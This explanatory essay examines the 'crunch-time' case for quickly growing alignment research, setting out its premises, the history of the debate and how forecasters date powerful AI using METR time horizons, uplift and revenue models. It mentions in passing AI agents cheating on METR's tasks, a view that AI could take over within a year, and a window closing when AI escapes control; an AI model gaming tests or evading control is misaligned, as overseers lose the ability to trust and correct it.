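# Short AI Timelines and the Case for Quickly Expanding Alignment Research

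## What is the crunch-time argument and where does it come from?

The crunch-time argument is that AI safety, the field that tries to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, should recruit and train many more researchers now because AI systems may be able to outdo people at most intellectual work within a few years. Its proponents think the field should do this even if its most experienced members have to put their own research aside. People have made versions of the argument since the 2010s, mostly on two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, which is named after a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many people who think powerful AI is close reject the conclusion. Some would leave most of the research to AI systems, and others would rather slow AI development.

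### Alignment, timelines and the intelligence explosion

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Most of the difficulty is in doing this for systems more capable than people. Developers commonly train chatbots towards answers that people rate highly, which works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. In his 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the example of a future model that helps run a business and proposes a long series of actions, along with the code to carry them out. The owner wants to know whether the plan breaks any law. People can't rate the plan if none of them can follow it, and asking the model only helps if the owner can tell whether it answers honestly.

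AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The most useful ones are probability distributions. For example, a forecaster might give a 20% chance that AI gets there within three years and a 50% chance within eight, and leave the rest to later decades. That forecaster thinks very short timelines are unlikely but may still plan for them.

The level of AI that a forecast describes matters as much as its date. Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, and two people can agree on "AGI by 2030" while expecting completely different worlds. Ajeya Cotra, who led grants for technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2024, described an example to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. On a panel she sat on, the moderator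 asked whether AI that can do everything humans can do would probably exist by 2030, and seven or eight of about ten speakers raised their hands. Eight of the ten then predicted that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When Cotra pressed some of them on this, they fell back on a much weaker idea of AGI, close to the products already on sale.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. A company uses its models to write code and run experiments for the next model, the next model does the same work better, and each round takes less time than the one before. This can go very fast only if people are no longer involved in every step, because waiting for human managers' approval would limit the pace. Cotra thinks that advances that would otherwise take ten to thirty years might then take a year or two,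 or even six months. Many economists don't expect this. By her account, they point out that growth in the richest economies stayed near 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, radio and computers, and they expect AI to be one more technology that keeps it there.

### The argument in five premises

Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Powerful AI may arrive within a few years.
2. At the present pace, researchers will probably not have solved alignment by then.
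3. More researchers would raise the odds of solving it.
4. The field can recruit those researchers and make them useful in time.
5. Raising the odds in this scenario is worth more than the other things the same people and money could do.

Therefore the field should recruit now, and its senior people should spend their time on recruiting, training and supervising.

The claims about arrival dates, the state of alignment, the effect of extra researchers and the speed of training are all empirical, though the evidence may come too late to be useful. The claim about what the effort is worth is about priorities, and people often leave it unstated.

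Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave one defence of prioritising short timelines. Nobody knows when a given risk will come, extra work on it brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on it later, so other things being equal, an hour of work now is worth more than an hour later. Cotton-Barratt concluded that society may be investing too little in scenarios where AI comes soon, even if those scenarios are unlikely, because there will be no later chance to deal with them. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* disputes the general rule because longer timelines leave more room to build up resources and understanding. The conclusion about senior people also needs a separate defence, since someone could accept that the field must grow and still want its best researchers to keep doing research while others recruit.

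The premises are also in tension, because the sooner powerful AI comes, the more urgent recruitment looks but the less research each recruit can do. There is an onboarding lag between recruiting someone and that person's first useful research. If powerful AI is *T* years away and the lag is *L* years, a recruit contributes *T* − *L* years of research, or none if *T* is smaller than *L*. With a two-year lag, a recruit contributes eight years of research if AI takes ten years, two if it takes four, and none if it takes two.

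Suppose a funder thinks powerful AI is equally likely to arrive in two years or eight. With the same lag, a recruit contributes three years of research on average, but all of that comes from the eight-year case. The recruit therefore helps only if timelines are longer, even though short timelines may have been the funder's reason for hiring. The argument is strongest for arrival dates a little beyond the lag, or for recruits who need hardly any training.

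### A deadline or a window

People use "crunch time" to mean either the last years before powerful AI arrives (the deadline sense) or the period when AI is rapidly automating AI research (the window sense).

Eli Tyre's *How do we prepare for final crunch time?* (2021) gives the fullest treatment of the deadline sense. Tyre begins with a claim he had heard from others: it is hard to know which alignment work is any good while powerful AI is still so far away, this will become clear only near the end, and most of the work that counts will therefore happen in the last few years or months. He calls that period "final crunch time" to distinguish it from a looser usage in which the whole century is crunch time. His own contribution is to ask what follows if the claim is right. The main job in 2021 would then be to equip whoever is working at the end.

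Tyre thought alignment research was so theoretical at the time for two reasons. Some researchers believed that patching visible failures would only push a system towards failures nobody could see, so only a deep theory would do. There were also no powerful systems to experiment on. He expected such systems to be available by crunch time, which should make the work much more like tinkering. Researchers would then need positions at the leading companies to study the newest models and get their results built into them. He recommended that they learn the relevant subjects beforehand and get used to picking up new tools quickly, since useful ones might appear monthly or faster. He also suggested that people spend a week or a month each year working as productively as they could, regardless of cost, and find out by trial how much rest gave them the most output.

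Very little of this is about recruitment. Tyre's premise can support recruiting now, because people who join now will have experience by crunch time, but it can equally support holding back, because it is hard to train people for work that nobody can yet identify. *Slowing AI: Crunch time*, a short post on the same question, lists reasons to value time near the end more highly: better models to study, a clearer idea of what the dangerous ones will look like, a larger field, and governments that are paying attention. It concludes that late time is roughly worth more, but that how much more depends on the goal and is unclear even for a particular goal.

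Cotra uses "crunch time" to mean a window that begins when AI has fully or almost fully automated research at the leading company and ends when AI systems become too powerful for anyone to control. By default she expects it to last something like six to eighteen months, and Wiblin, who interviewed her in October 2025, summarises her view as perhaps a year or less. She wants society to use the window to turn AI labour towards safety. She thinks work done during the window has to pay off quickly, and that slower work belongs in the years before it, such as stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines and making the public familiar with the idea of a treaty between the United States and China.

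In the deadline sense, crunch time is measured back from a date nobody knows, so people can tell when it began only afterwards. The window has observable signs, and Cotra would like companies to report some of them, such as the share of their code changes that AI both writes and reviews, and whether they are making discoveries faster than before. The deadline period can also begin years before the window opens.

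The two senses can lead to opposite advice. Suppose a senior researcher could supervise three newcomers, each of whom needs a year of training. An adviser who thinks in deadlines, and expects powerful AI in four years, says that it is crunch time and the researcher should take all three, because after training they will do a total of nine years of work before it arrives. An adviser who thinks in windows says that it isn't crunch time yet. When the window opens, with perhaps twelve months left, this adviser says that it is now crunch time and the researcher should take nobody, because newcomers would finish training just as the window closed. It would be more useful for the researcher to direct AI systems and check their output during that year.

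Rose Hadshar's *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* (2023) asks whether the term is worth having. Hadshar pictures all the decisions that affect how the arrival of transformative AI turns out as spread over time and varying in importance and in how easily people can influence them. Crunch time is a period when many important decisions that people can still influence fall close together. There may be no such period, because the most important decisions may already be past, come in several separate clusters, or lose importance gradually as people lose control. A crunch that lasts a day calls for different plans from one that lasts five years, and officials in Washington may face theirs at a different time from researchers in a company. It also matters who knows that the period has begun, because if only one company can see it, everyone else will go on as before.

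Hadshar mentions that announcing crunch time can be a signal to stop building up one's position for later and aim for direct effects. This use of the term fits poorly with the recruiting argument, because field-building, which means recruiting, training, funding and organising people to work on a problem, is a way of building up one's position. Someone who takes the signal this way will find "it's crunch time, so let's train more people" nearly contradictory. The recruiting argument makes sense only if advanced AI is close enough to worry about but far enough away for training to be useful.

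### How the argument developed

The last chapter of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI more capable than people, is titled "Crunch time". Katja Grace's reading-group notes, *Superintelligence 29*, summarise its advice as working on problems where an early answer matters and favouring projects that look good under many assumptions. Bostrom picked out strategic analysis and capacity building, by which he meant above all building a base of capable supporters, including donors, who could respond to new information. The notes also include the view of Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, who compared preventing AI from turning evil to fighting overpopulation on Mars. Ng thought it might be a real problem in hundreds of years, but that nobody could work on it productively yet.

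In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord examined when different kinds of effort are most valuable. Work on a specific danger decades ahead suffers from what he called nearsightedness, because the danger may turn out to be a different one, others may solve it anyway, or later tools may make it easy. Ord thought it plausible that such work had less than a tenth of the value it would have if people did it later. Building a movement is worth more when done early, because early supporters bring in more supporters, and an hour spent on it might eventually yield a hundred hours of labour. Some research also benefits from an early start because it needs serial time, which is calendar time for steps that must follow one another however many people are available, like building the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure how much weight to give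 to this last consideration.

Ord advised putting growth first and specialist research later, but he assumed there was a lot of time. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. With five years left instead of twenty-five, a movement's growth has much less time to compound, and research on today's systems is much less likely to prove irrelevant. Ord's reasoning then favours direct research over recruitment, unless recruits become useful very fast.

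By 2018 the predicted dates for AGI had moved closer. In *Taking AI Risk Seriously*, a LessWrong post from that year, Raemon called AGI plausible within ten years and quite likely within thirty, but admitted that an embarrassing part of these numbers came from what respected acquaintances seemed to think. Much of the post reports the opinions of Andrew Critch, a researcher who had founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Critch wanted more people thinking about AI safety full-time, and advised those with enough savings to live comfortably for three years to quit their jobs and work out how to help. He had more to do in the next six months than he had time for, and he couldn't confidently delegate complicated assignments because few people understood both the technical theory and the politics between organisations.

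This version of the argument already contains the conflict over senior people's time. Critch was short of people who could work without much guidance, and newcomers need years of guidance before they can ease that shortage. Raemon, who had watched others burn out, added that ten or twenty years is still "a marathon, not a sprint".

The answers to *Is it crunch time yet?*, an Effective Altruism Forum thread from about 2021, leaned towards no. One respondent advised people with suitable skills to follow a normal plan, such as a doctorate at the best AI programme that would take them, and "would much prefer having significantly better help in 5 or 10 years" to poor help straight away. The same person guessed that fewer than half of AI safety researchers would call it crunch time. Another respondent pointed out that Open Philanthropy was still funding several other causes and that the Future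 of Life Institute was paying for doctoral fellowships, which would be odd if it thought too little time remained for the students to graduate. Neither answer rests on a forecast of its own, but the advice about doctorates looks reasonable on one later forecast. A student who began a five-year programme in 2021 would have finished in 2026, before the early 2030s, when Cotra expects AI to surpass the best human experts at any task they can do remotely on a computer.

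Aschenbrenner's 2023 essay is the best-known statement of the complaint that too few people were working on alignment. He cited another post's estimate of about 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers, which he thought was right if counted generously. By comparison, he guessed that there were at least 100,000 machine learning researchers, based on the 30,000 people who had attended a single conference in 2021. At OpenAI, he wrote, about seven of some 400 staff worked on aligning systems more capable than humans.

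The ratio of roughly 300 to one is memorable but weak evidence about what alignment needs, because the larger number includes people whose work has nothing to do with AGI, and a ratio can't show how many researchers would be enough. Aschenbrenner put more weight on what the researchers were doing. He thought many worked on theory with little connection to real models, and most of the rest on methods that would predictably fail with more capable models. He wanted the world's best machine-learning researchers to work on alignment in billion-dollar projects like the American programme for Covid vaccines. Experienced machine-learning researchers need less training than students, so the onboarding lag weakens his version of the argument less than it weakens a call for beginners. Finding suitable people is a separate problem. By his account, OpenAI would have loved to hire more alignment researchers,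 but there weren't many great ones to hire.

Aschenbrenner was also optimistic that alignment could be solved, and his case depends on this, since extra researchers would change nothing if the problem were hopeless. He argued that slow progress so far was almost no evidence of how hard the problem is, because the same effort would not have been enough to build GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. A reader replied that people want incompatible things, so no AI could align with all of them, and that a busy safety field might reassure companies into going faster. Another reader answered that aligning with everyone is too high a target, because an AI that reliably did what one ordinary person wanted would be a tolerable outcome for humanity. Most alignment researchers understand their work as aiming for this narrower target.

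In early 2025, Alex Lintz wrote in *The Game Board has been Flipped* that there was a good chance the field was entering crunch time. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both said they expected AGI within about three years. Nearly everyone Lintz knew with longer timelines had moved to under five years, though Lintz allowed that groupthink might explain some of that. Over eleven years, the predicted dates in these texts moved from the 2040s to around 2030, which doesn't fit the complaint, sometimes made by sceptics, that such predictions keep being pushed back. None of the dates has passed yet, so the record doesn't show who is right.

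Lintz thought that even a 30% chance of AGI within four years could be enough to make that scenario a top priority, because it would come first and preparing for it often takes little away from preparing for longer timelines. Lintz advised readers to get a job at a leading AI company, make the public case for concern, build ties with the Trump administration and set up organisations that could adopt new AI tools quickly. The advice did not include a drive to train new alignment researchers, and Lintz told readers to discount heavily any plan that depends on several years of work.

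## How do forecasters estimate when powerful AI will arrive?

The case for urgent recruitment depends on forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, which forecasters make in several ways. Some ask AI researchers or experienced forecasters for their opinions. Others project when a measure of AI progress, such as the length of the tasks AI can complete, will reach a level they consider decisive. The most elaborate forecasts use computer models in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In November 2026, the best-known group of modellers concluded that AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development.

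### The milestones

AGI is a loose term, so careful forecasters name a more exact milestone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events that a timeline might predict, including the arrival of an AI system with a particular ability, an effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach three milestones with fairly strict definitions. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines one of them, Automated Coder (AC), as the point at which a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The engineers may still be useful at that point.

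The test for Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is similar but covers research. A company reaches SAR when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Research is harder than coding because it also requires research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and judge results without constant guidance. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could do any white-collar job, but not necessarily physical work such as plumbing.

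The choice of milestone can move a forecast by a year even when nothing else changes. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives November 2027 as Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AC. In the same August forecasts, he put a 50% chance on SAR arriving before 2029. Of the three milestones, SAR is the closest to the start of crunch time in Cotra's sense of a window.

### Asking people

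Surveys are the oldest method, and their results depend heavily on wording. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Its organisers asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The median date for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations (*Futures of Intelligence*, 2026).

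An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the two dates should be about the same. *Futures of Intelligence* attributes the gap to definitions. It seems more likely that many respondents had no settled forecast and answered according to whatever the question brought to mind. The forecasts also changed quickly, since the date for tasks in the same organisers' survey a year earlier was 2060, 13 years later than the 2023 figure. Everyone in the 2023 survey answered before AI agents could finish a day's programming on their own.

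Forecasting panels ask selected experts or people with good prediction records when powerful AI will arrive, while forecasting platforms let anyone answer and then combine the results. Both need questions precise enough for someone to judge later whether the event has happened, which can produce odd milestones. On Metaculus, one of the largest platforms, a long-running question about the first general AI system requires it to pass a two-hour adversarial conversation test and be able to assemble a model car, among other things. An AI that had taken over all AI research might not qualify if it was poor at controlling a robot arm. Skill at predicting events in other fields also hasn't carried over well to AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical events, had recently underestimated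 AI progress more than AI experts had.

Some prominent people changed their forecasts in November 2026. By Mowshowitz's account, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Both changes were part of a wave of revisions that followed a single METR report, so they aren't independent evidence.

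In 2020 Cotra tried to replace opinion with a calculation, known as the biological-anchors model. She used biological quantities to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. These anchors ranged from the computation a brain performs while a child grows up to all the computation in the evolutionary history of animals. She then estimated when falling prices and rising budgets would make that much computation affordable. Her median was about 2050, which she revised to about 2040 in 2022. The lowest and highest anchors differed by roughly seventeen orders of magnitude, so the answer depended mostly on how much weight she gave each one. AI systems could do few economically useful tasks in 2020, so her method took little account of their abilities, which are the starting point for newer methods.

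### Extrapolating time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the measurements that most of these forecasts have used. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating, and METR fits a curve for the agent's chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes a person *h* hours. A simple form of the curve is

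*p*(*h*) = 1 / (1 + (*h*/*H*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *h* equals *H* the chance is one half, so *H* is the 50% time horizon. Forecasters who want more reliability use the 80% horizon, which is shorter. With *b* = 1, for example, a system with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. The AI's even odds are an average across tasks of that length, so its chances on a particular task can be much higher or lower. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because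 a thousand people could share them out.

To turn a horizon into a date, a forecaster needs three numbers: the present horizon *H*₀, the horizon *H*\* that the milestone requires, and the doubling time *d*. If the horizon keeps doubling every *d* months, it reaches *H*\* after

*t* = *d* × log₂(*H*\*/*H*₀)

If the present horizon is 16 hours and the milestone requires 2,000 hours, about a working year, the horizon must grow 125-fold, which is about seven doublings. That takes 28 months if each doubling takes four months and 49 months if each takes seven.

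There is evidence for both doubling times. Wijk and colleagues found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they measured about 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. Growth has been faster since 2024. When METR revised its estimates in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the new rate at tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold, which means a doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the fast growth to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could raise spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but they can't once it is a large part.

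The slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from 40 hours to 2,000 takes 5.6 doublings, or 20 months at that rate, which points to the summer of 2028. If the old seven-month rate returned, the date would be early 2030.

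Later doublings may be easier than earlier ones, and so take less time, because someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the same 5.6 doublings would take 16 months, and any number of doublings would fit within 36 months of the start. Forecasters disagree strongly about how much to allow for this, and there isn't enough data yet to settle the question.

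Errors in measuring the present horizon shift forecast dates less than one might expect. METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would need for them. When METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its task suite in January, only five of the 31 long tasks had measured human times. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the two ends of that interval are about 13 months of progress apart. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite, and the November update added much longer tasks.

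ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about four months of progress. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

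In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether multiplying a time horizon by the same factor always represents the same amount of progress. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that tasks taking people between about two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens conclusions from the early part of the trend more than those from recent growth, because recent time horizons are longer than 30 minutes.

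The required horizon of 2,000 hours is the hardest number to defend. It is a guess, and a working year of METR's tasks is quite different from a year in a job. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check, and METR compares them to what a new hire with little background could do. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check at about 20 times the horizon on METR's suite. It puts the horizon on randomly chosen work inside AI companies at a half or a third of METR's. At the current rate, the first horizon is about 16 months of progress ahead of METR's, and the second is four to six months behind. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the shortfall on real work is far larger.

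Some AI research doesn't fit on this scale at all. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If this kind of judgement improves more slowly than coding, the formula's forecast could be about right for AC but much too early for SAR.

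### Extrapolating uplift and revenue

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project was dissatisfied with time horizons because it was unclear which horizon corresponded to AC, or whether any finite horizon did. Lifland and colleagues came to prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies. An engineer who uses AI to do in one day what used to take two has an uplift of 2.

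An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate uplift minus one. If that quantity doubles every *d* months, the time needed to go from a present uplift of *u*₀ to a required uplift of *u*\* is

*t* = *d* × log₂((*u*\* − 1)/(*u*₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These estimates give 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and put AC in May 2028.

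The required uplift matters less to this forecast than the present uplift, which is more uncertain. Using the full model's required uplift of 32 instead of 20 would add only three or four months. An experiment by METR found a present uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a present uplift of 1.2 moves AC to about May 2029, and an uplift of 4 moves it to about September 2027.

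The doubling time comes from similar surveys. Anthropic's staff reported that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model at the time, Mythos Preview, was above the company's longer trend. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to other researchers who thought growth was slower. The staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but unless the exaggeration was increasing, it would distort the growth rate less than the level of uplift.

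The revenue method estimates how much the leading AI company will be earning when it reaches AC. The group fitted a curve relating revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks, and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points. The index was rising by about 15 points a year, so if AC corresponded to ten times today's revenue, it would be about a year away. The group expected revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year, in which case AC would be 14 to 17 months away. Revenue figures are harder to dispute than staff surveys, but they measure progress toward AC less directly, because a company can earn more by giving its customers a larger share of its chips, even if its models get no better at coding.

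Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for AC, which surprised the forecasters and made them somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admitted that they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

### Models with feedback

Simple extrapolation leaves out the feedback that would drive an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is meant to include it. It tracks effective compute, meaning the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in software. As models improve, they do more of the coding, so a company can run more experiments. Later they also get better at choosing experiments, so the company learns more from each one. Both effects make training more efficient and produce better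 models, which speed up research further. The supply of chips slows this process because experiments need chips to run.

Forecasts are very sensitive to whether feedback will keep building on a recent acceleration. Suppose a milestone is 24 months away at the old pace of progress, and AI has already made progress 1.7 times as fast. If the speed stays at 1.7 times the old pace, the milestone is 14 months away. If the speed doubles every six months from there, the milestone is about eight months away.

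Engineers who work twice as fast don't double a company's progress if they then spend longer waiting for experiments to finish. A given speed-up in overall progress therefore implies a much larger uplift in people's work.

The model also depends on many assumptions, including how quickly research taste improves and how useful extra coding is when chips are scarce. The forecasters give ranges for these numbers to reflect their uncertainty, and run the model many times. They then use their own judgement to adjust the results for things the model omits. In August, Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030, which Halstead cut to 60% to allow for unknown obstacles. Eli Lifland also put AC later than the model's estimate, but shortened the time from AC to the later milestones because the model left out AI's contribution to designing and making chips.

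### The 2026 updates

When the AI Futures Project launched the model in December 2025, it predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, mainly because the forecasters now expected less acceleration from AI before then. They then moved their dates earlier three times in 2026.

In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had adopted METR's revised measurements and added new models, and both shortened their median doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. For Kokotajlo, each remaining doubling would therefore take about six weeks less. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered the 80% time horizon required for AC from three years to one, which brings AC about six months closer by the simple formula. That change is a judgement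 about what AC requires, so METR's measurements can't test it.

The August update changed the method more than the dates. Lifland and colleagues added the uplift and revenue approaches, and made the model account for the time a company needs to train a new AI before it benefits from better software. That lowered the chance of an extremely rapid intelligence explosion. They also clarified that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which some of the group had assumed before and others hadn't. The three forecasters gave these dates for AC:

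| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are a little over two years apart, while the 90% dates are forty years apart. The forecasters agree fairly closely about how soon AC could come but much less about what happens if the current approach runs into trouble, so quoting only the medians leaves out most of the disagreement.

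The November update was a much bigger change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated that AI progress at the company was about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

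All the forecasters now thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. They used several methods to date SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-times speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
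| Extending the growth in uplift for each point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| A simple feedback model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date deserves the least weight. Lifland and colleagues got it by keeping only the model runs in which AI had already sped up progress as much as METR's report implied. Such runs were very unlikely under the model, so the mismatch may mean that some of the model's assumptions are wrong, and not only that the world is in one of its faster scenarios. The forecasters looked for the cause of the mismatch but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

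The other methods avoid that problem, but most of them depend on evidence from inside Anthropic, so the six estimates together are less informative than six independent ones would be. If staff exaggerate their uplift, or if METR overestimated the acceleration, several of the dates would be too early.

Others drew somewhat different conclusions from the same evidence. Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration keeps compounding, though she called this a naive extrapolation. Mowshowitz put the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thought some people were wrong to treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. Still, if nobody slows development, he would be surprised to reach the end of 2028 without something close to SAR.

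The November forecast applies only if nobody slows development substantially, though the forecasters themselves were calling for a pause. If SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, the overall chance is 45%.

The difference between the August and November forecasts matters a lot for recruitment. Someone who starts training in December 2026 and takes two years to onboard will be at least a year too late if SAR arrives in 2027. Under Lifland's August forecast, the same person had a 50% chance of contributing for at least a year before AI reached AC, an easier milestone than SAR.

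## How far can the forecasts be trusted?

Forecasts that move by a year within three months are hard to plan around. Sceptics take the movement as evidence that nobody can predict the arrival of powerful AI to within a few years. The forecasters reply that they learned something new and would be worse forecasters if they had ignored it. Their earlier predictions offer some evidence of who is right.

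### The record

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario with numerical predictions in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the predictions for 2025 with what happened. In February they concluded that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July they had more data, and a preliminary analysis raised the figure to about 75%.

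They gave each prediction a multiplier, where 1 means events matched the story's pace and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. They then averaged by category, which gave overall figures between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction separately would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%, but they thought this was a worse guide. The headline figure therefore depends on how they chose to average the scores for their own forecasts, and they chose the less flattering method.

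AI 2027's individual predictions varied a lot in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, more than the $18 billion predicted. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model behind the scenario, which is the fairer comparison for judging the model. They grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error but is the fairer comparison for judging what readers were shown.

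Uplift also fell behind, mostly because *AI 2027* had overestimated it at the start. In a later comment, the AI Futures Project noted that METR had not yet published its trial of AI coding tools when *AI 2027* appeared, so the grade was arguably too harsh. The timing excuses the mistake, but the mistake still affects the dates because uplift has further to rise from a lower starting point.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the story's 2027 events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved those dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Nine months later, their group thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 after all. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up METR attributed to AI was five months ahead of the story's schedule.

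A good forecaster may revise often. Someone who expects to move a date earlier next month should move it now, so a good forecaster's next revision should be equally likely to go either way. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and it then moved them earlier three times in a row. Three revisions in a row would share a direction a quarter of the time by chance, so this is only slight evidence that the group reacts too slowly. The failure to foresee METR's November finding is stronger evidence against the group's model, because the model's main purpose is to predict the pace of AI research.

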